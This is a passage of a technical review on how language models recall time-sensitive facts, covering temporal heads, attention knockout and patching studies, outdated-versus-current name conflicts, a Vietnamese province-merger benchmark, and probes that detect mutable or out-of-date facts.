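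Intervening on the whole residual stream, rather than on particular heads, can also work. In *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025) ran a year by itself, such as "2022", through Llama 2, saved the resulting vectors and added them to the activations at the start of an undated question. Asked for Japan's current prime minister, the 7B model had answered Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. With the vector for 2022 added, it answered Fumio Kishida. In their main comparison, the method improved scores by up to 10 points over undated questions and up to 5 points over questions that included the year.

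*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* repeated the search for temporal heads on three newer, smaller models and found three in Gemma 2 2B but no apparent ones in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B. Those two models still answered many questions with dates correctly, so either the method missed their temporal heads or a model can use the year in a question without them.

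### Two routes from the year to the answer

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced the year's influence from position to position. They used TempLAMA, the set of dated queries from Wikidata, with four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama. Every prompt had the same form, which they divide like this:

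| In | 2010 | , | Cristiano Ronaldo | played | for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | year | | subject | relation | last position |

Before each query came five completed examples about other people, years and relations, to show the model the format.

Their first experiment was attention knockout. They blocked one part of the sentence from attending to the year, over nine neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

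Δ*p*(*Y*, ℓ) = *p*(answer, with attention from *Y* to the year blocked around layer ℓ) − *p*(answer, with nothing blocked).

*Y* is the subject, the relation or the last position. If blocking the subject from the year cut the probability of "Real Madrid" from 0.6 to 0.4, Δ*p* would be −0.2.

In all four models, blocking the subject from the year did harm in the early and middle layers. Blocking the last position from the year did harm only from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation word made little difference. So the year's information travels by two routes:

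- On the subject route, "Cristiano Ronaldo" takes in the year, and the last position then takes information from "Ronaldo".
- On the direct route, the last position takes information from "2010" itself.

### How the year changes the subject's vector

Knockout shows that information from the year must reach the subject, but not how it changes the subject's vector. To find out, Niwa and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the 2020 prompt but replaced the vector at "Ronaldo" in one layer with the corresponding vector from the 2010 prompt.

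The patch raised the logit of the 2010 answer and lowered that of the 2020 answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For subjects with more than two answers over the decade, the logits of the remaining answers barely changed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers. So after "In 2010", the vector at "Ronaldo" favours the club he played for in 2010 rather than every club he played for.

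There is a simpler explanation to rule out. The year might add the same vector to every subject, a kind of "2010" stamp, and later layers might combine the stamp with a list of clubs and dates. In that case, the difference between 2010 and 2020 should be the same for Ronaldo as for anyone else:

*h*(Ronaldo, 2010) ≈ *h*(Ronaldo, 2020) + *τ*,

where *h* is the vector at the subject's last token and *τ* is the average difference between the two years for other subjects. Niwa and colleagues compared patching in the subject's true vector with adding this shared offset. In both cases they blocked every later position from attending to the year, so that only the patched vector could supply it. The table shows how much of the logit gap between the two years' answers each one recovered.

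| | Llama | Qwen | Ministral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True vector for the other year | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Shared year offset | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The offset gives at most about a quarter of the true vector's effect, and none of it in DeepSeek. Most of the year's effect on a subject's vector therefore varies between subjects. It may still be similar within a smaller group, such as footballers, but an average over many kinds of subject would miss that, and Niwa and colleagues don't test for it.

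The last position then has to extract the right kind of fact from the subject's vector. When Niwa and colleagues changed the relation, for instance from "played for" to "was attending", different heads attended to the subject. Changing the year altered this pattern much less, in every layer of every model. They also picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject depended most on the relation and removed what those heads copied from the subject to the last position. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random. On the subject route, the year therefore mostly changes what the subject's vector contains, while the relation mostly determines which heads extract information from it.

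### How the year acts at the last position

To isolate the direct route, Niwa and colleagues calculated what attention copied from the year to the last position in the 2010 run and in the 2020 run. They added the difference to the 2020 run in every layer and left everything else in place. They then measured how far the model had moved towards the 2010 answer:

*R* = (LD after − LD for 2020) / (LD for 2010 − LD for 2020).

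LD is the logit of "Real Madrid" minus the logit of "Juventus". If it is −3 in the 2020 run, +3 in the 2010 run and −0.6 after the change, then *R* = 2.4/6 = 0.4.

Across the four models, *R* was between about 0.37 and 0.49. In a repeat of the experiment that held the last position's MLP outputs fixed, *R* fell to 0.01 or less. So the information that attention brings from "2010" hardly favours any club by itself, and MLPs have to turn it into a preference for Real Madrid. This preference appears only in the upper layers.

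This is closer to what Yan and Jia found for lists, where MLPs at the last position promote the answers. It differs from the final step in Geva and colleagues' account, where attention does most of the extracting.

### How the two routes combine

Since *R* stays below a half, the direct route can't account for the whole effect of the year. To measure each route's share, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year in all layers except along the routes they wanted to keep. The gain *G* is how much a route increases the right answer's lead over another year's answer, compared with blocking the year completely. They found that

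*G*(subject) + *G*(direct) ≈ *G*(both).

The sum was within 5% of the combined gain in three models and 7% below it in DeepSeek, so the two routes work mostly in parallel. In a separate experiment, weakening the subject route did not appear to strengthen the direct route.

With both routes open, the models recovered 69% to 90% of the year's full effect. The rest must pass through other tokens, such as the comma or the relation word. Blocking the relation word over nine layers had little effect earlier, but this experiment cut off every token outside the two routes from the year in every layer.

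Among prompts where at least one route helped, both helped in 73% to 82% of cases, or 42% to 66% under a stricter threshold for counting a route. The balance between the routes depended on the kind of fact.

| Relation | Subject route's share of the two gains |
|---|---|
| Position held | 64–75% |
| Employer | about 50% |
| Member of sports team | 20–46% |
| Owned by | 14–34% |

The direct route usually contributes more for a footballer's club, while the subject route usually contributes more for a politician's office. Patching the subject's vector showed the same pattern, moving the right answer's logit by 59% to 77% of the difference between the two runs for offices but only 29% to 50% for sports teams. Individual facts that relied more on one route in one model also tended to do so in the others, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.82. Two of the four models share an origin in Llama, which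 may explain some of this agreement. Niwa and colleagues do not establish why the relation matters.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Park and colleagues identify individual attention heads, while Niwa and colleagues identify positions, ranges of layers and the MLPs at the last position, but not particular heads. The two accounts are compatible if temporal heads are some of the heads that copy information from the year along either route.

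There is some evidence for the subject route. Park and colleagues' attention maps show the attention heads they studied linking the year with the subject. In a separate test, they disrupted the input "In 1999, Lionel Messi was a member of sports team" and then restored parts of it. Restoring the vectors for the subject and year had the largest effect, especially around layers 10 to 20, and they concluded that the year mainly merges into the subject. However, Niwa and colleagues describe the evidence as a single illustrative example.

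When Niwa and colleagues disabled "time-sensitive" heads, the top answer changed in only 2% to 5% of prompts, less often than when they disabled random heads. This need not contradict Park and colleagues' findings about temporal heads, which they defined differently. Niwa and colleagues selected heads whose attention to the subject changed with the year, and removed only what those heads copied from the subject to the last position. The test wouldn't affect a head that copies the year into the subject's vector, because that happens earlier.

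The accounts differ on how concentrated the process is. Park and colleagues conclude that specialised components handle most of the recall of dated facts. But disabling two heads lowered Llama 2's score on presidents by only 5 points, and the drop should have been far larger if those heads carried most of the year's influence. Park and colleagues also found "backup" temporal heads, which appear in fewer of the circuits and might make up some of the loss. Niwa and colleagues' results suggest a more spread-out process, with two parallel routes and a remainder that uses neither.

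*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* adds evidence about MLPs at an earlier stage, using transcoders, which are wider substitutes for MLPs. Only a few of a transcoder's units, called features, are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active at the year token whatever the year. Reversing them lowered the score on questions about 2020 from 0.91 to 0.38, and the model began to favour its answer to a question about the most recent case. Disabling 31 arbitrary features lowered the score to 0.74, so part of the damage was not specific to time. These features may help to build the information that both routes later carry.

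Nobody has yet combined the two methods. Researchers could disable a temporal head only where it copies from the year to the subject and then, separately, only where it copies from the year to the last position. If Park and colleagues' heads belong to the subject route, the first change should harm the model's answers more than the second. The two studies used different models, but Park and colleagues also found two candidate heads in Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to one of Niwa and colleagues' models.

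### Where the two-route account may not apply

Niwa and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Smaller models answered too few of the questions, and testing larger ones would have taken a lot of computation, because the interventions require about 150 times as much per example as an ordinary prediction. The most capable current models may divide the computation differently.

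The prompts were all in English, with a year at the start. The subject route requires the year to come first, since a token's vector can't depend on later text. In "Which club did Cristiano Ronaldo play for in 2010?", the vectors at his name are the same whatever year follows, so the year can influence the answer only through later tokens. The tests on Gemma included questions with the year at the end. Reversing the 31 year features had much the same effect on those questions, so the year evidently affects the answer without the subject route. Niwa and colleagues didn't test full dates or dates implied by an event.

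They also kept only facts for which a model gave the right answer in at least two different years, and dropped pairs of answers that begin with the same token, as "Manchester United" and "Manchester City" probably do. These choices make the interventions easy to interpret but leave out every case where a model gives an outdated answer. If a model answers "Real Madrid" for 2020, the year's signal may have been too weak on both routes, or the model may never have stored the move to Juventus.

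## Why an outdated answer can win when the newer one is stored

Suppose a model's training text covered both chief executives of Harlow Mills, the invented company that Ruiz ran until the end of 2022 and Cole has run since. When asked "Who is the chief executive of Harlow Mills?", the model gives "Ruiz" a higher probability than "Cole". The order reverses when the question is "As of 2023, who was the chief executive of Harlow Mills?" The weights are the same both times, so they probably contain some link between Cole and the job, even though "Ruiz" is the more likely answer to the undated question.

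*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls this a parametric temporal conflict, because both answers come from the model's weights, or parameters. For a question *q* and a date cue *c*, a conflict requires two inequalities:

- P(old holder | *q*) > P(new holder | *q*)
- P(new holder | *q*, *c*) ≫ P(old holder | *q*, *c*)

The second sign means "much greater than", though in practice the researchers counted any lead.

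A model that had stored neither name could meet both conditions by luck, since one of two names always scores higher. The researchers therefore excluded every fact for which the new holder's name scored below −3 even with the date. The score is the average of log *p* over the name's tokens, so −3 corresponds to about 5% per token.

This filter is fairly lenient. A four-token name passes with a probability of only 0.1% for its first token if each of the other three gets 20%, and the end of a name is often easy to guess from its beginning. The filter removes the clearest cases of missing knowledge, but a name may pass even if the model would never produce it.

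### Two rates that measure different things

The researchers took 8,746 successions between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The old holder had to have served at least 180 days, and the new holder had to start within 60 days of the old holder's leaving. A program checked these conditions, but the researchers had not finished a planned manual check of 200 records when the paper appeared.

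Four base models then scored the two names in each record, with and without a date from the new holder's term.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old name ahead without a date | 53.0% | 54.4% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| New name ahead with a date | 47.5% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| Both of these, in all records | 2.4% | 3.6% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Records that pass the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
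| Conflicts among records that pass | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The 53% to 54% in the first row includes every succession, whether or not the model has stored it. A model that had stored none of them would rank the old name above the new one about half the time. Even with a date, the new name ranks higher in only about half of the comparisons.

The "new" holder has often been replaced too. For example, one record covers the French presidency passing from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012. Neither man is the right answer to "Who is the head of state of France?", and a model that scores Sarkozy above Hollande may still score Emmanuel Macron above both. The first row therefore shows a slight lean towards the earlier of two names, which is a weaker finding than a preference for outdated answers over current ones.

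Without a date, Llama ranks the old name above the new one in 540 of every 1,000 records. Adding the date puts the new name ahead in 73 of these and leaves the old name ahead in the other 467. Those 467 must include many successions that Llama never stored, and perhaps some that it stored but this date cue failed to retrieve. Only the 73 meet both inequalities. After the filter, conflicts make up 10.3% of the successions that Llama has plausibly stored.

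Adding the date also switches some records the wrong way, from the new name to the old. In Llama, the new name leads in 460 records without a date and 505 with one. Since 73 records switched to the new name, 28 must have switched to the old one. If the date acted only as a change of wording, it would switch near-ties about equally in both directions, and Llama's switches are far from equal. The same calculation for Qwen-2.5-1.5B gives 24 switches to the new name and 19 to the old, so most of its conflicts before filtering could be near-ties.

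The smaller rate therefore supports the claim that conflicts exist, at least in the three larger models. It doesn't measure how often users get outdated answers for this reason, because the records sample successions, not the questions people ask. The rate may also leave out facts that a different date cue would have recovered.

Conflicts are most common for heads of state. Before filtering, they occur in 23.5% of Llama's records for this group, roughly three times the rate for any of the three largest groups. This is probably because a conflict requires the model to have stored both names, and models store information about heads of state unusually well. However, the set contains only 183 head-of-state records.

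Different models rarely have conflicts over the same facts. Of the 1,287 records on which at least one of the four models had a conflict, only six were shared by all four. Mistral and Llama share 193, while the two Qwen models share 38. The researchers take this as a hint that training text of a similar age matters more than a shared design. But Mistral and Llama have more conflicts overall, and both overlaps are about five times what chance would produce given each model's total, so the comparison doesn't support one explanation over the other.

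### What reverses the preference

The researchers tried several ways to move the new name ahead in the filtered conflicts, which numbered 101 for the smallest model and 596 for Llama. Without intervention, the success rate is zero by definition.

| New name moves ahead | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date placed before the question | 61% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
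| Instruction to give the most up-to-date fact | 42% | 28% | 15% | 19% |
| Patching one layer | 72% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| Learned direction | 52% | 62% | 29% | 38% |
| Random direction | 26% | 18% | 24% | 31% |

Each conflict qualified because a date had reversed it, but a date recovers only 61% to 81% of them because the recovery test used different wording. The researchers identified conflicts with "As of 2023, who was …?" and tested recovery with "In 2023:" followed by the original present-tense question. So between a fifth and two fifths of the conflicts depended on how the prompt gave the date.

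Herel, Mikolov and colleagues (2024) also found that wording matters. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models*, they put different dates before news headlines and checked which date made each headline most probable. Three small models identified the right year 31.5% of the time when the prefix began "It is" and 26.9% of the time when it began "On".

Instructing Mistral and Llama to give the most up-to-date fact worked less well than a random push. One likely reason is that base models are not trained to follow instructions.

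The researchers patched the undated run by copying in the vector from the last token of the dated prompt, one layer at a time. Patching had almost no effect in the first 60% of the layers. It worked best at layer 23 of 28 in both Qwen models and at the last layer in Llama. By that point the vector largely determines the first word of the answer, so the patch more or less copies over the dated run's answer. The result fits Niwa and colleagues' finding that a year produces a preference between answers only in the upper layers. It shows where the effect of the date has arrived but does little to explain why the old name was ahead.

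The researchers also averaged the difference between dated and undated vectors over many conflicts, then added a multiple of that average to the vector in an undated run. This flipped the answer in 29% to 62% of conflicts, and in 32% to 54% for subjects left out of the average. As a control, adding a vector of the same size in a random direction flipped 18% to 31%.

That control matters more than the headline ranges suggest. If a random change can reverse up to 31% of conflicts, the old and new names must have nearly equal scores in many of them, so almost any change could reverse the order. Every conflict was selected because the old name scored higher, so a reversal can only favor the new one. A random change strong enough to completely randomize the order of the two names would reverse about half of the conflicts.

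The learned direction beats the random one by 26 and 44 points in the two Qwen models, but by only 5 and 7 points in Mistral and Llama. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* appears to use a single random direction for each model, so it's hard to tell how much the random baseline would vary. I'd count these results as good evidence for the direction in Qwen and weak evidence in the other two.

The direction isn't very selective either, since it changed 15% to 22% of the preferences between the two names on a control set of facts without conflicts. It also worked about as well in an early layer where patching had almost no effect, so its success in a layer isn't evidence that the preference is located there.

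"Recovery" here means that the new name outscored one particular rival, so the name may still not appear in an answer. When the models wrote freely after a dated question, the new holder's name appeared in only 1% to 15% of the conflicts. Many replies named nobody, such as one stating that Sri Lanka's head of state is the President. All of these results also depend on knowing in advance which facts are in conflict, which no one can yet detect reliably.

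Fine-tuning also seems to partly change which period a model answers from by default. *Set the Clock* reports that LLaMa2, whose training text ran to 2022, mostly answered undated questions with knowledge from around 2019. Further training moved its answers towards a chosen year, even when the questions didn't mention time. A version tuned towards 2010 did up to 2.8 times as well as the original on that year, though some of that gain could come from facts learned during the tuning.

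### A merger of provinces

A succession replaces one holder with another, but a merger can change thousands of facts at once. Deployed chat models also give written answers instead of scores for two names. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tests chat models' written answers about facts changed by a merger.

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. It also abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes, urban wards and townships with 3,321 new units, which Phan and Nguyen call wards for short. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province. That province merged into Ho Chi Minh City, so Hòa Hiệp's territory is now part of the city. A model that has stored the old map and the merger could work this out without seeing a page about Hòa Hiệp written after the reform.

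Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models, in Vietnamese, which province a place was in. The test places were wards in provinces that a 2025 reform had merged into one with a different name. They asked each question plainly, with a date ("as of" a month after the reform), and with the reform named ("after the 2025 reorganisation"). They counted a model as knowing the reform if, when the question named it, the model gave only the new province for at least half of the test wards.

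Twenty models passed. The true number may be higher, because the researchers discarded three runs that had too many empty replies, and two of those runs would have passed. Only one of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own machines passed.

Of those 20 models, 14 each named only the new province in answer to at most 11% of the plain questions. The best, Muse-Glimmer-30B, reached 55%, but its chat template had supplied the current date. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 51%.

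Six models reached 100% when only a date was added, and eight did when the reform was named. Some models needed this stronger hint. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, got 20% with a date and 78% with the reform named.

Phan and Nguyen's strict score counts an answer as wrong if it mentions both provinces, which hides differences between models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on plain questions, yet 86% of its answers mentioned the new province, usually after the old one. Such answers are much more useful to someone writing an address than the old province alone. GPT-5.5, by contrast, gave only the old province every time, even though the service the researchers used to access it had apparently supplied the date.

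Because the question itself contained the old province, a model could have copied it. Phan and Nguyen therefore repeated the test with only the ward and its district, using pairs that were unique in the country. Nineteen of the 20 models still gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plain questions. DeepSeek's model gave the old province alone 98% of the time, so it was recalling the old province, not copying it from the question.

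A harder objection is that the question names an abolished district, so a reader could fairly take it to be about the old map. To test this, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their post-reform names, with no district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had mostly answered from the old map when given an old address, but now put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers. Much of their apparent failure may therefore come from reading the question literally. DeepSeek's model still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so a literal reading doesn't explain its answers nearly as well.

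The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the underlying fact is the same. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could all name the successor of each of the 29 absorbed provinces without being given a date. But they were asked which province the area of Bình Dương, for example, is in, and that wording already hints that Bình Dương is part of another province.

Guessing could account for many of the right answers in Nakshatri and colleagues' multiple-choice test. Phan and Nguyen's test gives stronger evidence that a model stored the newer fact, because the model had to produce the new province's name itself. The model could still guess the name correctly once the question mentioned a merger, and Phan and Nguyen designed their controls partly to catch that.

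### A date in the question and a date in the system prompt

Chat services often put today's date in the system prompt, where the user doesn't see it. If a model used that date to select its facts, users could get the current answer without mentioning the date in their question. Phan and Nguyen compared different placements of the date on 80 test wards, using questions that didn't name the old province. They planned this comparison after seeing their first results, and ran each condition once.

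They also ran some models both with and without reasoning, which is intermediate text that a model generates before its answer. The table shows the share of answers that named only the old province.

| Where the prompt gives the date | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "Today is …" in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
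| "As of …" in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models | 0% for seven of eight models |

When GPT-6 answered without reasoning, moving from the first placement to the second cut its old-only answers by 74 percentage points. All eight models improved, but Tencent's HY4 improved by only 8 points, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did well with both placements, giving old-only answers 19% of the time with the first and 1% with the second.

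The two rows differ in both wording and position, so Phan and Nguyen also swapped the wordings and found that position matters in its own right. Moving the "today is" sentence into the question helped six of the eight models, by 14 to 76 points. Moving the "as of" instruction into the system prompt helped only three and made GPT-5.6-Terra worse.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may establish the current date, while a date in the question limits which facts the question is about. A model can treat 2026 as the current year and still answer with facts it associates with an earlier date.

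Reasoning helps a model use a date, but doesn't by itself remove its preference for the old map. When the question included a date, reasoning raised Claude Haiku 5.5's score on the original addresses from 20% to 94%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 51% to 9% when there was no date, mostly because Sonnet then named both provinces, the old one first. Reasoning may lead Sonnet to explain the change in full, which lowers its strict score.

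A tool that returns today's date didn't solve the problem either. Five of six models running without reasoning never called it. GPT-6-Luna called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time. When Phan and Nguyen put the tool's result into the conversation themselves, 69% to 99% of answers still named only the old province.

The most direct evidence that a hidden date can matter comes from Muse-Glimmer, whose standard template includes today's date and the model's training cutoff. Removing both lowered its score on the plain questions from 55% to 9%. Two people could therefore run the same weights with different templates and reach opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the reform.

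These percentages are imprecise. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, and wards from the same province share an answer. Phan and Nguyen estimate that a set this size can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Repeating some runs changed the overall rates by up to 10 points, and adding a plain system prompt changed a few of them by as much as 45 points. The drop for GPT-6 is too large for these effects to explain, but they could change the ordering of models with similar scores.

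### Places whose answer stayed the same

A model could score well on the test wards by assuming that every province had changed. Phan and Nguyen therefore asked the same questions about wards in provinces that kept their names. The reform did not affect 11 of these 34 provinces, and the other 23 absorbed neighbouring provinces. In both cases the old answer is still right, so a date cue should not change it.

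It did for most of the 20 models, but Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 placed some of these wards in a neighbouring province when the question gave a date or named the reform, which lowered their accuracy by 18 to 21 points. Both models had stored the fact that provinces merged, but applied the merger too widely.

Models that failed the knowledge test provide a second check. Naming the reform raised MiniMax-M3's score on the test wards from 0% to 43%, probably because the model guessed a plausible neighbour. Giving only a date raised the scores of MiniMax-M3 and two similar models to no more than 8%. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the gain from a date as the better measure of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use when asked a plain question.

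A larger set of questions, including some about new ward names and rewritten addresses, separates changes of province from changes of ward. In the strictest control, where neither had changed, seven small models that didn't know about the reform got 73% to 91% of the questions right, compared with at most 1% when both had changed. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a model can answer the control questions by repeating a name from the question, without knowing any Vietnamese geography.

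Muse-Glimmer got only 40% of that control right. When asked for the successor of a ward that hadn't changed, it named a different ward 80% of the time. Someone who checked only the changed places would miss this error.

### Merged, divided and renamed units

Phan and Nguyen's conversion table pairs each old ward with every new ward that took over some of its territory.

| Type of change | Pairs | What happens to the old ward |
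|---|---|---|
| Merged | 9,462 | it becomes part of a ward formed from several old ones |
| Divided | 972 | its territory goes to two or more new wards |
| Renamed | 5 | it continues alone with a new name or unit type |
| Unchanged | 127 | it continues alone with the same name and unit type |

A merged ward has one successor, so "Which ward is this area in now?" has one right answer. In 1,641 of the merged pairs, the new ward took the old ward's name, so a model that repeats the name is right even if it has stored nothing about the merger. But the name now covers a larger area, so the old ward's population figure would be wrong for the new one.

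The 441 divided wards have no single successor, so an address in one of them can't be matched to a new ward without a street or hamlet. Phan and Nguyen therefore used divided wards only in questions about the new province, which still have one right answer. No question tests whether a model recognises that a ward was split and asks for more detail.

Most wards that got a new name in the reform had also merged, and so few were only renamed that the results provide almost no evidence about renaming alone. When a model gives the old name for a ward that was renamed and merged, it may be missing the merger, the new name or both.

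The detailed ward results also show that the conflict explanation has limits. DeepSeek's model, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer placed 68% to 84% of the test wards in the right new province, but named the new ward for at most 4% of those whose name had changed. A date cue probably wouldn't help much with the ward names, because these models had apparently stored the merger of the provinces but little about changes below that level. Claude Opus 5.5 did better, naming 65% of the new wards when the question mentioned the reform.

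### Companies that merge or change their names

The evidence on companies is thin. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* includes 208 changes of chief executive, and in the three larger models conflicts were more common for these than for changes of chairperson or head coach. But in each record the company stays the same and only its chief executive changes.

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) follows changes in business, sport and economic policy from January 2024 to October 2025. It assumes that the models' training text ends before 2024, so the newer facts are missing from the weights. This suits its question of how to supply new information to an outdated model, but leaves open whether a model that had stored the fact of a corporate merger would use that fact.

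One suggestive example about renaming comes from *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which prints several models' answers to whether Facebook, the corporation, changed its name. A model trained on example replies answered that it had become Meta Platforms. After further training with DPO, a method that uses pairs of better and worse replies, the model answered that the name had not changed, even though the same reply mentioned the October 2021 announcement of the new name. The reply added, falsely, that nothing had come of the announcement. This is a single question, chosen to illustrate a weakness of DPO, so it can't show how often such denials happen.

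A company version of the Vietnamese test would need to replace wards with brands or subsidiaries. Researchers could ask a model who owns a former Mobil refinery, once with a date after the 1999 merger and once with no date, and ask the same about refineries whose owner never changed. They would have to exclude former Mobil refineries that ExxonMobil later sold, because "ExxonMobil" would then be an outdated answer too.

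## Whether a model's internal states mark a fact as out of date

Paris Saint-Germain's coach could change next month, unlike Marie Curie's birthplace. If a model's vectors reflect this difference, developers could use them to decide which answers to check. Knowing which facts have changed since the training cutoff would be more useful, but it's hard to see how the vectors could reflect this, because the model has no text about those changes.

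### Facts that can change

In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested whether six models, each with 7 billion weights, represent mutable and immutable facts differently. They sorted 35 Wikidata relations into 13 mutable ones, such as head coach, 12 immutable ones with a single answer, such as place of birth, and 10 immutable ones with several answers, such as a country's neighbours. The third group controls for having several answers, because shuffled training text links a club with several coaches much as it links Chile with several neighbouring countries.

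They ran complete statements through each model, trained a linear probe on the last token's vector, and tested it on relations absent from its training data. The probe was typically 85% to 89% accurate at separating mutable facts from single-answer immutable ones, and 74% to 88% accurate when the immutable facts had several answers. A classifier that used only the words of the sentence templates was 64% and 60% accurate, respectively.

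Immutable facts in this dataset tend to be about better-known subjects, so the probes might have detected fame rather than mutability. To check, Fierro and colleagues grouped the facts by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject. One of the less-covered groups had 964 single-answer immutable facts and 840 mutable ones. Calling every fact in that group mutable would be right about 46% of the time, but the probes were right 85% to 95% of the time.

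The probe could also be using the type of answer as a shortcut. Two of the three mutable relations in its training data have people as answers, and none of the immutable ones do. But half of the mutable test relations have other types of answers, such as clubs and record labels, so a probe that detected only whether the answer was a person would average about 73% in the single-answer test. The classification of relations is also rough, since "immutable" includes a company's headquarters and a person's citizenship, which can both change.

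Fierro and colleagues also found mutable facts easier to update, though they made the updates in the prompt ("Imagine that …") rather than in the weights. Llama-2 gave the new answer for 73% of mutable facts and 57% of single-answer immutable ones, while the original LLaMA showed the reverse, at 59% and 72%. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, confirmed the finding on four of the original models. On Gemma 3 it held for the 4-billion-weight version, but the 1-billion and 12-billion versions showed almost no difference. Another dataset, DynamicQA, had led to the opposite conclusion, but more than half of its "temporal" facts had just one more Wikipedia edit than its static ones. Dey and colleagues consider the question open.

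A model can often judge from a question's wording whether the answer may change, even if it hasn't stored the answer. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models whether the answers to real and generated questions could change. The best, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average F1 score of 0.875, where guessing gives 0.637. A small classifier trained on the questions alone scored 0.906. A classifier trained on MuLan's kind of Wikidata facts scored only 0.34, so the distinction it had learned didn't carry over to these questions.

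### A probe for changes after the cutoff

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to detect drift, their term for a fact changing after a model's cutoff. Their dataset has 3,511 queries about 1,342 facts. Each fact pairs an entity with one of four relations (head of government, head coach, chair or owner), and each query adds a year between 2010 and 2026. They kept only years that had a single holder throughout.

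They define a fact as drifted if its holder at the cutoff differs from its holder in April 2026, when they copied the data from Wikidata. The labelling procedure in their appendix seems instead to mark a query as drifted if the holder in the query's year took over after the cutoff, so a query about 2014 could never count as drifted.

They sorted the answers into five main categories. The examples come from Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022.

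| Category | Drifted? | Question | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct: the right holder | no | Who chairs the Bank of England in 2014? | Carney | Carney |
| Anachronism: a holder whose term ended before the cutoff | no | Who owns Dynabook in 2020? | Toshiba | Sharp |
| Stale recall: a holder whose term ended before the cutoff | yes | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique |
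| Obsolete-current: the holder at the cutoff | yes | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro |
| Confabulation: no recorded holder | yes | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić |

"Wolf" was the newest answer Llama-2 could have stored, while "Tuchel" was already outdated at the cutoff. "Bilić" may be a mix-up, since Slaven Bilić once coached Lokomotiv Moscow. The five categories cover 22% to 46% of answers, depending on the model. Most of the rest are wrong answers about facts that hadn't drifted.

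Elbadry and colleagues took the vector *h* at the first proper token of the answer, so it already carries information about the name the model is giving. The probe converts it into a probability of drift,

*ŷ* = σ(*w·h* + *b*),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

loss = −[*y* log *ŷ* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *ŷ*)] + λ‖*w*‖₁.

*y* is 1 for a drifted query and 0 otherwise, so the first part is large when the probe is confidently wrong. The second part is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes most weights to zero.

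They used 80% of the facts for training and 20% for testing, and kept all queries about each fact in the same set. Otherwise the probe could memorise from a 2024 query in training that Pennsylvania's governor had changed, and then get the 2025 query right in testing.

The year in the question is another shortcut, because most drifted queries are about years after the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore repeated the training and testing on only those years.

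| Model | Cutoff used | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

This weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it, because a holder is more likely to have left by three years after the cutoff than by one year after. The three models with the latest cutoff have the lowest scores. For these models, the probe has fewer years after the cutoff to use as a shortcut, but also fewer drifted examples to train on.

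In every model, the probe's average score was negative for anachronisms and positive for stale recalls. Both name past holders, so the probe isn't simply responding to old names.

### Drift, correctness and confidence

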